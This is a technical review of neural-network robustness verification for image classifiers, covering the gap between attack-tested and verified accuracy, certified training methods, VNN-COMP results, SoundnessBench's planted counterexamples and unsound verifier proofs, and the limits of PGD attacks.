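The distributions show that the ranking of two networks can depend on the radius. At radius 0.012, the network net was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At radius 0.04, the order reversed, with 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. A table with only one of these radii would not show the reversal. Of the twelve networks, relu_4_1024 has the highest median critical radius, but its minimum is relatively low, so its weakest images are much less robust than its typical image.

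These percentages leave out misclassified images, so a network can look robust here while getting many unaltered images wrong. This matters when comparing the twelve networks, because their test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%.

The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an image that is easy to attack on one network is only moderately likely to be easy to attack on another. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can therefore fail on different images.

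For eleven of the twelve networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, meaning one in which the logarithm of the critical radius follows a bell curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of correctly classified images that are robust at radius ε would be

1 − Φ((ln ε − μ)/σ).

Two numbers would then describe the whole curve. But the sample for each network had at most 100 images from each dataset split, so failing to reject the pattern is only weak evidence for it. The pattern also mostly disappeared when Bosman and colleagues trained two of the MNIST architectures adversarially.

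### Where the critical radius stays uncertain

For harder networks, there was often a wide range between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest radius with a known counterexample. Bosman and colleagues call this range the verification gap. It is measured in units of radius, and its average corresponds to the area under the gap curve, except that the counterexamples come from the verifier instead of a separate attack.

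For these networks, they used α,β-CROWN or the earlier complete verifier, with a one-hour limit per radius. The table shows some of the test-image results. A search is blocked if a timeout or memory failure occurred inside the final range, and an image is unsolved if the verifier gave no answer at any radius it tried.

| Network | Training | Blocked searches | Unsolved images | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
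| MNIST, fully connected (nn) | Ordinary | 4.9% | 0 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected (nn) | Adversarial (PGD) | 35.1% | 0 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convMedG) | Ordinary | 78% | 0 | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional (convMedG) | Adversarial, 0.1 | 98.9% | 0 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 43.9% | 29.8% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Adversarial (PGD) | 29.8% | 61.7% | 0.023 |
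| CIFAR-10, residual | Adversarial (single-step) | 3.3% | 59.5% | 0.027 |

Bosman and colleagues attribute the many blocked searches on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset to radii close to the critical radius, the boundary between safe and unsafe. Far below this radius, a proof tends to be easy because even loose bounds are enough, and far above it, counterexamples are usually easy to find. Near it, the smallest margin is close to zero, so even slightly loose bounds fail to prove robustness, and counterexamples are rare. A verifier can therefore fail to resolve an image at the radius in a published table but settle it quickly at half or twice that radius.

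The averages for CIFAR-10 exclude unsolved images, which makes the results look better than they are. The residual network has the fewest blocked searches in the table, but only because most of its images were unsolved. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their further analysis for this reason.

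## Networks trained to be verified, and the effect of width

On the largest networks in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, interval bounds proved nothing after adversarial training but left only small gaps after certified training. Certified training adjusts the weights until a loose bound becomes tight, so it can close a gap without any progress in verification. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and newer training methods sacrifice some of the tightness to regain accuracy, which widens the gap again.

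### How training tightens a loose bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In interval training, usually called IBP (for interval bound propagation), Gowal and colleagues added a second loss for the worst case. Interval bounds give a range for each class score, and the worst case combines the lowest score for the correct class with the highest score for every other class. The full loss is

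L = κ · (loss on ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (loss on worst-case scores).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½ during training, while the radius rises slowly from zero.

The worst-case scores depend on the weights, so training can reduce the loss by making the bounds tighter. Take the earlier example with two cancelling neurons and multiply both by a weight w:

m(x) = 0.03 + w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x)

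The margin is 0.03 for every w, and the interval bound is 0.03 − wε. Adversarial training gives no signal to change w, because no attack can lower the margin. Interval training shrinks w because doing so raises the bound, which becomes exact at w = 0.

The cancelling neurons in that example were useless, so nothing was lost, but often such neurons are needed. Suppose two neurons compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer computes a − b, which equals 2x₂. If each input can move by ε, the output can move by 2ε, but interval bounds allow 4ε because they treat a and b as independent. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) calls the ratio of the true range to the interval range the propagation tightness, and computes it on a linear approximation of the network. For these two neurons, it is 0.5. A value near 1 means that few signals cancel as they pass through the network, which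 restricts what the network can compute.

Mao and colleagues found much higher tightness in networks trained for larger radii. At small radii, the networks with the best verified accuracy had a tightness close to zero, so interval training had been restricting networks more than necessary. At large radii, tightness and verified accuracy had no clear relationship.

Certified training also leaves fewer unstable neurons for branch and bound to split. Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons were unstable by counting those that switched on or off across 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share of unstable neurons was about a third as large after interval training as after EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

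Gowal and colleagues measured how much verified accuracy an exact solver could add beyond interval bounds on networks trained with those bounds. On MNIST, the solver added less than 0.7 percentage points at each of four radii. On CIFAR-10, it added 0.48 points at a radius of 8/255 but 5.90 points at 2/255. The interval bounds were tighter at the larger radius, where training had restricted the network more.

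### Mixed losses and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case loss, because an attack can miss the worst input. Interval training overestimates it. MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, mixes the two:

L = (1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (loss from interval bounds)

SABR (2023) gets a similar effect by computing interval bounds only over a small box around an attacked image. Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check it after training.

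Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with each method and verified it with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. For the networks with certified training, they also counted the counterexamples that MN-BaB found, so the gap consists of unresolved images. All figures are percentages, except the gap, in percentage points.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack accuracy | Verified accuracy | Gap |
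|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | about 72 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 0.11 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 1.95 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 | about 36 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 | 0.20 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 | 0.77 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 | 0.61 |
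| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 | about 33 |
| | IBP | 26.77 | 19.84 | 19.82 | 0.02 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 21.16 | 20.96 | 0.20 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 | 0.76 |

With ordinary training, the same network reaches 91.27% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 47.96% on unaltered TinyImageNet images. Interval training for radius 8/255 therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by almost 43 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by 37.

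The "about 0" entries are again based on ten images each. They do not independently confirm the similar estimate by Melis and colleagues, because four of the five teacher networks in that work are almost certainly the same as these, with exactly the same ordinary and attack accuracies.

Ranking the three networks with certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from smallest gap to largest orders them from least to most robust. IBP has the smallest gap, and its robust accuracy is at most 56.10%. MTL-IBP's gap is 30 times as wide, but its robust accuracy is at least 64.41%.

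The weight α controls the trade-off. Melis and colleagues tried eight values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, using their own loss, which replaces the attack term with one that trains the network to imitate an attack-trained teacher. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and attack accuracy rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply, widening the gap between attack accuracy and verified accuracy.

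The choice of loss can have the same effect. Melis and colleagues compared their method with De Palma's CC-DIST, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its output scores. They used the same teacher, software and verifier for both. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had higher attack accuracy than their method, 69.97% against 68.38%, but lower verified accuracy, 59.80% against 65.20%. The gap was 10.17 points for CC-DIST and 3.18 for their method.

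A small gap can also occur alongside very low accuracy. Gowal and colleagues used interval training to train a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on a downscaled version of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. At radius 1/255, its attack accuracy was 9.12% and its verified accuracy 6.13%, a gap of about three points. But a third of the images that withstood the attack remained unverified, and accuracy on unperturbed images was only 15.96%, compared with 51.16% after ordinary training.

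### When the verifier does not match the training

Networks trained with mixed losses need a stronger verifier than networks with pure interval training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained several published networks for CIFAR-10 and verified them with CROWN alone, without branch and bound. At 2/255, the results were:

| Training | Attack accuracy | Verified by CROWN | Gap |
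|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 57.50% | 53.21% | 4.29 |
| SABR | 64.06% | 46.29% | 17.77 |
| MTL-IBP | 68.76% | 50.09% | 18.67 |

By this measure, IBP produces the most verifiable network, but it ranks last of the three in Mao and colleagues' results with a complete verifier. MTL-IBP's published figure with a complete verifier is 63.24%, about 13 points above what CROWN proved for the retrained copy. CROWN therefore probably caused most of the 18.67-point gap.

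The same problem affects the search for good training settings, where complete verification of every candidate would take too long. Kaulen and colleagues searched with fast incomplete verifiers and used a complete one only on the best candidates. The rank correlation between the fast and complete results was only 0.33 among ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, but 0.98 among twelve at 8/255.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) proposes running several incomplete verifiers in turn, from fastest to slowest, and stopping at the first proof. If every verifier is sound, one proof is enough to count an image as verified, so the combined verified accuracy is at least as high as that of the best single verifier. This guards against relying on a verifier that is poorly suited to how the network was trained.

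The opening example is a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained on a semidefinite bound. The network could be robust on at most 48% of the images. A linear verifier proved robustness on 14%, a semidefinite verifier different from the one used in training proved it on 22%, and the two together proved it on 36%. The gap between the 48% limit and the proven share was therefore 34 points with the linear verifier alone and 12 with both. Running the linear verifier first also cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes.

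The example is less convincing evidence of mismatch than it looks. Since 14 + 22 = 36, the two verifiers proved no images in common. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter, so it should have proved everything that the linear verifier did. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, and these failures probably account for the entire 14-point gain. The earlier semidefinite-trained network is clearer evidence of mismatch. Raghunathan and colleagues proved an error bound of 35% on it, while Wong and Kolter's method proved a bound of only 99%.

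### Six networks at two widths

The best recent data on network width come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It describes a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six MTL-IBP networks. Before choosing the competition problems, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out.

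Three of the networks have the standard seven-layer design, and three are wider versions of it. The wide version that Kaulen and colleagues use has twice as many filters in every convolutional layer, which raises the number of neurons for CIFAR-10 from about 230,000 to about 459,000.

The ceiling, the highest value robust accuracy could have, is the percentage of images verified plus the percentage that timed out. Ordinary accuracy minus the ceiling is the percentage of images for which the verifier found a counterexample, assuming every correctly classified image ended in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of test images.

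| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified | Timed out | Ceiling | Counterexample found | Timeouts as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 | 10.92 | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 | 10.76 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 | 20.36 | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 | 21.82 | 3.7% |
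| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 | 11.04 | 7.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 | 9.53 | 12.4% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verified accuracy is almost six points lower for the wide network, but the ceiling is two points higher. The wide network may be the more robust of the two even though the verifier proves less about it. Suppose that the same fraction p of the timed-out images is robust for both networks. Their robust accuracies are then

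standard: 66.04 + 6.58p
wide: 60.28 + 14.33p

and the wide network is ahead if p is above 0.74. That is plausible, since in the experiments with affine-image SDP-CROWN a better verifier proved robustness for most of the images that β-CROWN had left unresolved. But those were different networks under a different norm, and nobody knows p here.

At 8/255, both the ceiling and verified accuracy fall as width increases. The wide network has 0.89 points less verified accuracy and nearly the same number of timeouts, so it is less robust for any shared value of p. The two networks' ranges overlap slightly, between 35.49% and 35.92%, so the wide network could still be the more robust of the two.

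TinyImageNet shows a third pattern. Verified accuracy rises by 0.54 points with width and the ceiling rises by 2.19, so the gap widens from 2.36 to 4.01 points. Despite its wider gap, the wide network is ahead for any shared p and scores higher on every accuracy measure in the table.

The smaller of these differences could be due to chance. The competition data include only one network of each kind, and when Kaulen and colleagues retrained their own networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points. The differences at 2/255 are far too large to be due to chance.

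However, width may not be the only thing that changed. The benchmark description does not give each network's α or specify whether the two widths shared the same settings. The wide network at 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy, more timeouts and lower verified accuracy, but setting α too small has the same effects. The MTL-IBP network from Mao and colleagues has an ordinary accuracy of 78.82% and a gap of 3.28 points. The standard network in the competition has the same width, but its ordinary accuracy is 83.54% and its gap is 6.58 points, twice as large, although the verifiers also differed.

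### Why the larger radius has fewer timeouts

For the standard CIFAR-10 network, timeouts fall from 6.58% at 2/255 to 1.34% at 8/255, but these figures come from two networks, each trained for its own radius. On a single network, a larger radius makes more neurons unstable and usually widens the gap until the attack starts to succeed on most images. The network trained for 8/255 was trained to keep its bounds tight over a box four times as wide in every direction, and its ordinary accuracy is 26 points lower.

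There are also fewer images left to verify at 8/255, where only 36.83% are correctly classified and have no known counterexample, compared with 72.62% at 2/255. This accounts for part of the fall in timeouts, but the timeout rate in the last column of the table, which adjusts for it, still drops from 9.1% to 3.6%.

Mao and colleagues found the same trend for MTL-IBP, with a gap of 3.28 points at 2/255 and 0.61 at 8/255. The gap is smaller at the larger radius because training for a large radius produces a simpler network, not because verification gets easier as the radius grows.

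### How much tuning moves the numbers

Researchers usually compare a new training method with the published figures for older ones. Mao and colleagues instead reimplemented the main methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside a network), and tuned each method by grid search. Kaulen and colleagues then ran an automated search over many more settings, including the optimiser, the length of each training phase and the radius used in training. They trained 300 networks for each method and test setting.

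The table gives ordinary accuracy, then verified accuracy, in percent. When Kaulen and colleagues list two networks for a method, the table shows the one with the higher verified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Earlier publication | Grid search, 2025 | Automated search, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
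| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

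For SABR on TinyImageNet, better settings raised verified accuracy by 8.4 points and ordinary accuracy by almost 12 over the originally published results. In the 2025 comparison, IBP and MTL-IBP differed by 7.9 points in verified accuracy on that dataset, so changing the settings of one method raised verified accuracy about as much as several years of new methods appeared to.

At 8/255, the verified accuracies of IBP and MTL-IBP are within half a point of each other in all three columns, and IBP, the older method, is slightly ahead in the last. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mao and colleagues found that 452 of 10,000 digits could not be verified for any of six certified networks. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be zero.

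A single pair of accuracies can also hide the trade-off between them, so Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison does better on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. At 2/255, SABR tends to be best for ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for verified accuracy, so the best method depends on which accuracy matters more.

Most of these figures are probably too high as estimates for new images, because researchers in this area commonly choose their settings based on test-set results. This doesn't invalidate the proofs. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings. At 2/255, the fronts were worse for every method, though part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

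The time limit mattered less for comparisons within one architecture. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Comparisons between architectures are more sensitive to it. In a smaller experiment with a 300-second limit, Kaulen and colleagues tuned networks of several widths and depths at 2/255. The wide seven-layer network performed very well, but standard-width networks made up more than half of the front for SABR, especially at the end with high verified accuracy. They caution that a short limit may favour smaller networks, and the wide competition network's 14.33% timeout rate, even at 1,000 seconds, supports this.

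### The records at 8/255

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The best accuracy under attack they knew of for adversarial training was 47.04%, 15 points higher. The current records are 73.71% under attack and 40.39% verified, so the gap has more than doubled to 33 points, even though verifiers improved greatly over the same period.

The best verified ReLU network, from Melis and colleagues, has a verified accuracy 37.87 points below the record accuracy under attack. Only 0.85 of those points are the gap between that network's own attack-tested and verified accuracy. Mao and colleagues adversarially trained a network with the same seven-layer architecture, and its 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack helps break down the other 37 points.

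| Step | From | To | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack-tested network to the seven-layer network with adversarial training | 73.71% | 42.48% | 31.23 |
| Seven-layer network, adversarial training to certified training (attack accuracy) | 42.48% | 36.69% | 5.79 |
| Same certified network, attack accuracy to verified accuracy | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |

The first step reflects a much larger network, far more training data and better adversarial training. The second is the accuracy under attack that a network of fixed architecture loses when it is made verifiable.

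However, the limits of verifiers account for more than 0.85 points of the difference, because they are also why researchers use small networks and certified training. A verifier that worked on large adversarially trained networks would make the first two steps unnecessary, and the verified record could then rise to the true robust accuracy of the best attack-tested network, which is unknown. Even with today's verifiers, better training could narrow the difference by producing more robust networks that are still easy to verify. For example, SortNet's verified accuracy at 8/255 is 4.55 points higher than that of the best ReLU network, and its ordinary accuracy is slightly higher too, because its architecture limits how far its outputs can change. At 2/255, though, it reaches only 56.94%, about eight points less than the ReLU network from Melis and colleagues.

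## Hidden counterexamples and stronger attacks

The previous sections mostly attributed gaps to the verifier or to the network's training. Counterexamples that the attack missed also widen the gap, but nobody knows how many there are when no complete verifier can decide whether each input is robust. Zhou and colleagues got around this by training networks to have counterexamples at points they had chosen in advance. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. Its main purpose is to test verifiers, since any proof of robustness for an input with a planted counterexample must be false.

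### Planting a counterexample

For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 values and randomly assigned each to one of two classes. They planted a counterexample near ten of the inputs and none near the other ten, so that developers could not assume every proof was wrong. Input values lie between −1 and 1, and the radius is 0.2 or 0.5.

A planted counterexample changes every input value by 98% to 100% of the radius, up or down at random, so it sits near one corner of the allowed box. With 25 input values the box has 2²⁵ corners, about 34 million, and with 75 it has about 4 × 10²².

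Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L_planted + L_adversarial

L_planted trains the network to predict the wrong class at the planted point, but only until that class leads by 0.01. The usual training loss would keep increasing this lead, which would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

L_adversarial is the ordinary adversarial training loss on all 20 inputs, and training on it removes the counterexamples PGD can find. The two losses conflict, and training on the newest attacked inputs tends to undo the network's corrections on older ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept the attacked versions of each input from the last 300 passes through the data and trained on all of them.

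Both measures were needed to keep most of the planted counterexamples hidden. On four versions of one convolutional network, training with both kept an average of 5.8 to 10 of the ten counterexamples hidden, depending on the version. Without the cap on the lead, the average was at most 1.2, and when training used only the newest attacked inputs, none stayed hidden.

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked the networks again with AutoAttack and a much stronger PGD, with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start. PGD used at most 150 starts and 150 steps during training. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two networks, they also estimated the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified one. This distance averaged 0.00026 on a network with radius 0.5 and 0.00073 on one with radius 0.2, so these counterexamples lie just across the decision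 boundary.

### False proofs from three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran the verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Marabou (2023 and 2024 versions) on the benchmark, allowing 100 seconds per input. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits neurons into on and off cases and one that splits the range of the inputs. The table shows how many planted inputs each verifier declared robust.

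| Networks | Planted | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
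| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but some of the networks barely tested them. Neither tool supports the vision transformers, and neither proved anything on the average-pooling and tanh networks, even for inputs with no planted counterexample.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of values with its mean. The library's code for this layer was correct only when the step between patches equaled the patch width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Comparing the two verifiers' results would not have exposed the bug, because in neuron-splitting mode both "proved" all nine inputs on the second network.

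A false proof of robustness narrows the gap as much as a valid one. On the larger vision transformer's ten inputs with planted counterexamples, attack accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy is zero. Marabou's verified accuracy is 100%, so its gap is zero. α,β-CROWN correctly proved none of the ten inputs robust, so its gap is 100 points. Ranking the two verifiers by gap would therefore place Marabou, which is unsound, above α,β-CROWN.

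No verifier gave a false proof on any of the 137 planted counterexamples in the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. Most networks in the earlier sections use the same kinds of layers, so this is some reassurance about their verified accuracies.

But SoundnessBench can miss serious errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the cases in branch and bound. On four convolutional networks, no false proof appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%. These networks are hard to verify, and even a broken verifier probably runs out of time on most inputs before completing a false proof.

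### Marabou's perfect score

Marabou's error had already affected a public result. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, describe a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team designed with two small vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them. For each network, the team chose 100 CIFAR-10 images at radius 1/255, after removing images that an attack could break and images that a simple bound could verify. This selection made attack accuracy on the remaining 200 about 100%.

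α,β-CROWN verified 79 of the 200 images and Marabou verified all of them, which gives gaps of 60.5 points and zero. Neither tool found a counterexample, so the organisers had no grounds for a penalty. Marabou received the full 100 points for the benchmark and finished second in the competition with 594.1. Without those points, it would have finished fourth, behind PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0.

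After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's results were unsound. For these networks, Marabou passed the problem to the solver Gurobi, which could report no solution even when there should have been a counterexample. Marabou's developers suspect that Gurobi also explains the false proofs on SoundnessBench, but nobody has established the exact cause. It is also unclear how many of the 121 images that only Marabou "verified" have counterexamples. Many may be robust, but Marabou's results are not evidence that they are.

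The choice of images made the error hard to notice, because a false proof is obvious only when somebody has a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a warning from the benchmark's designers that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. A CIFAR-100 benchmark in the same competition keeps about 18% of images with known adversarial examples as a check. This check is limited because a verifier that starts with an attack will usually find adversarial examples for these images and never run the code that builds proofs. The 2025 competition added a version of SoundnessBench in which every input has a hidden counterexample.

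### How much restarts help

The usual way to strengthen PGD is to restart it from more random points. Suppose that a single restart finds a counterexample for a given image with probability p. The starting points are independent, so r restarts all miss with probability

(1 − p)^r.

For p = 0.001 and r = 1,000, the attack fails 37% of the time. Reducing this to 1% takes about 4,600 restarts. If p is one in a million, an attack with 1,000 restarts fails 99.9% of the time.

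A long run of failures therefore puts an upper limit on p but doesn't show that p is zero. If 1,000 restarts all fail, values of p above about 0.003 become implausible, because they would give less than a 5% chance of that many failures. But any counterexample means the image is not robust, however small p is.

The probability also differs from image to image, which can make an attack look finished too early. Suppose that 100 test images have counterexamples, with p = 0.5 for 50 of them, 0.01 for another 30 and 0.00001 for the last 20. The expected number that PGD misses is:

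| Restarts | Counterexamples missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 47.2 |
| 100 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 |
| 10,000 | 18.1 |

After 10,000 restarts, 18 of the 100 images still have counterexamples that the attack has not found. The attack accuracy hardly changes between 1,000 and 10,000 restarts, so a researcher who saw only that accuracy could reasonably conclude that the attack had found them all.

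### Better attacks on networks with nothing planted

A better attack raises p itself. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identified three common reasons why PGD fails on networks not designed to resist it.

One reason PGD can miss a counterexample is that the loss can be almost zero. If the network scores the correct class far above the others, rounding can reduce the loss and its gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected this by targeting the second most likely class, for which the loss is large.

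Another problem is that ReLUs switch on or off as the input changes, so a gradient computed at one point may be wrong a short distance away. In one network, a single large attack step switched 7.73% of the ReLUs. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the gradient reduces this problem.

PGD can also need more steps to find counterexamples. With five steps, accuracy under attack was 7.11% for a network trained with an excessive penalty on large weights and 0.12% for one trained without the penalty. With 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so its apparent advantage came entirely from stopping the attack early.

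Lee and Chandrakasan tested their corrections on four networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method to be verifiable. Both versions of PGD used five random starts and the same number of gradient computations. The ceiling in the table is the highest robust accuracy possible given the counterexamples that exact verification found. For the last three networks, it follows from the results of Tjeng and colleagues. The last two columns give the difference between attack accuracy and this ceiling, in percentage points.

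| Network and radius | PGD | Corrected PGD | Ceiling | Missed by PGD | Missed by corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A, 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40% | 2.56 | 1.69 |
| MNIST-B, 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.88% | 3.08 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-A, 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | 50.16% | 1.60 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-B, 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.71% | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The corrections lowered attack accuracy by only 0.58 to 1.61 points, but these changes are large relative to the gap. On MNIST-B, the gap fell from 3.15 to 1.54 points with the same network and proofs. The corrected attack still missed counterexamples on all four networks.

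Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between network sizes. Lee and Chandrakasan compared a small CIFAR-10 network with a version 16 times as wide, both with ordinary training. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the wide network's accuracy was 10.14 points higher under plain PGD, but the difference was 0.41 points under the corrected attack. Much of the effect came from near-zero losses, which were more common in wider networks. With plain PGD, the gap would have grown with width even if the verifier performed equally well on both networks.

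The size of the correction also depends on how the network was trained. For a large residual network at radius 4/255, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.76 points when the network was trained adversarially and by 5.25 points when training limited the spectral norm of each layer.

AutoAttack guards against some of these failures, but it missed all 206 planted counterexamples in SoundnessBench. It can also miss counterexamples on networks without planted ones, as the adapted attack on the RobustBench entry showed.

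Branch and bound can also help find counterexamples, because it splits the allowed set into smaller regions where a counterexample may be easier to find. The sigmoid networks in SoundnessBench have 11 planted counterexamples in total. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for four of the inputs with planted counterexamples when it split the input range, but none when it split neurons. PGD with 1,000 restarts also found none.

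Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, combine branch and bound with a different attack. They write the input z of each unstable ReLU as the difference of two numbers:

z = s − t, s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0, s·t = 0

The last condition forces at least one of the numbers to be zero, so s equals ReLU(z). An optimiser searches for the lowest margin by adjusting the input and all the neuron values together. Every solution corresponds to a real input, up to a tiny numerical tolerance, so its margin is an upper bound on the true minimum m*, just like a margin found by PGD. The search is much faster than exact verification on hard images because it has no 0-or-1 variables, but it can stop at a local minimum.

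On 100 CIFAR-10 test cases, PGD found margins that averaged 0.17 above the reference minimum at radius 0.01 and 0.204 above it at radius 0.03. E-Globe's average errors were 0.0005 and 0.003. The comparison favours E-Globe, because PGD ran for an average of 0.002 seconds, while E-Globe could take up to 30 seconds on cases with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons, in which time PGD could have made thousands of restarts.

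The experiment also reports no attack accuracies, so it doesn't show how much E-Globe would narrow a gap. Lowering an image's best known margin from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves attack accuracy unchanged, because an unresolved image counts as attacked only once the margin becomes negative.

### Whether ordinary networks hide counterexamples

SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples don't show how often ordinary networks have hidden ones. The 206 survivors out of 260 measure how well the training method hides counterexamples, and ordinary training has no loss that rewards hiding them. The networks also learned random labels for only 20 inputs each, which is very different from learning to recognise photographs.

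Exact verification is much better evidence of how often attacks miss counterexamples in ordinary networks, and its results vary widely. On the five networks that Tjeng and colleagues settled, PGD missed counterexamples for between 0.27% and 9.76% of test images. On the MNIST version of CNN-A-Adv, PGD missed none in the sample that BICCOS verified. A researcher therefore can't assume that A − R is negligible.

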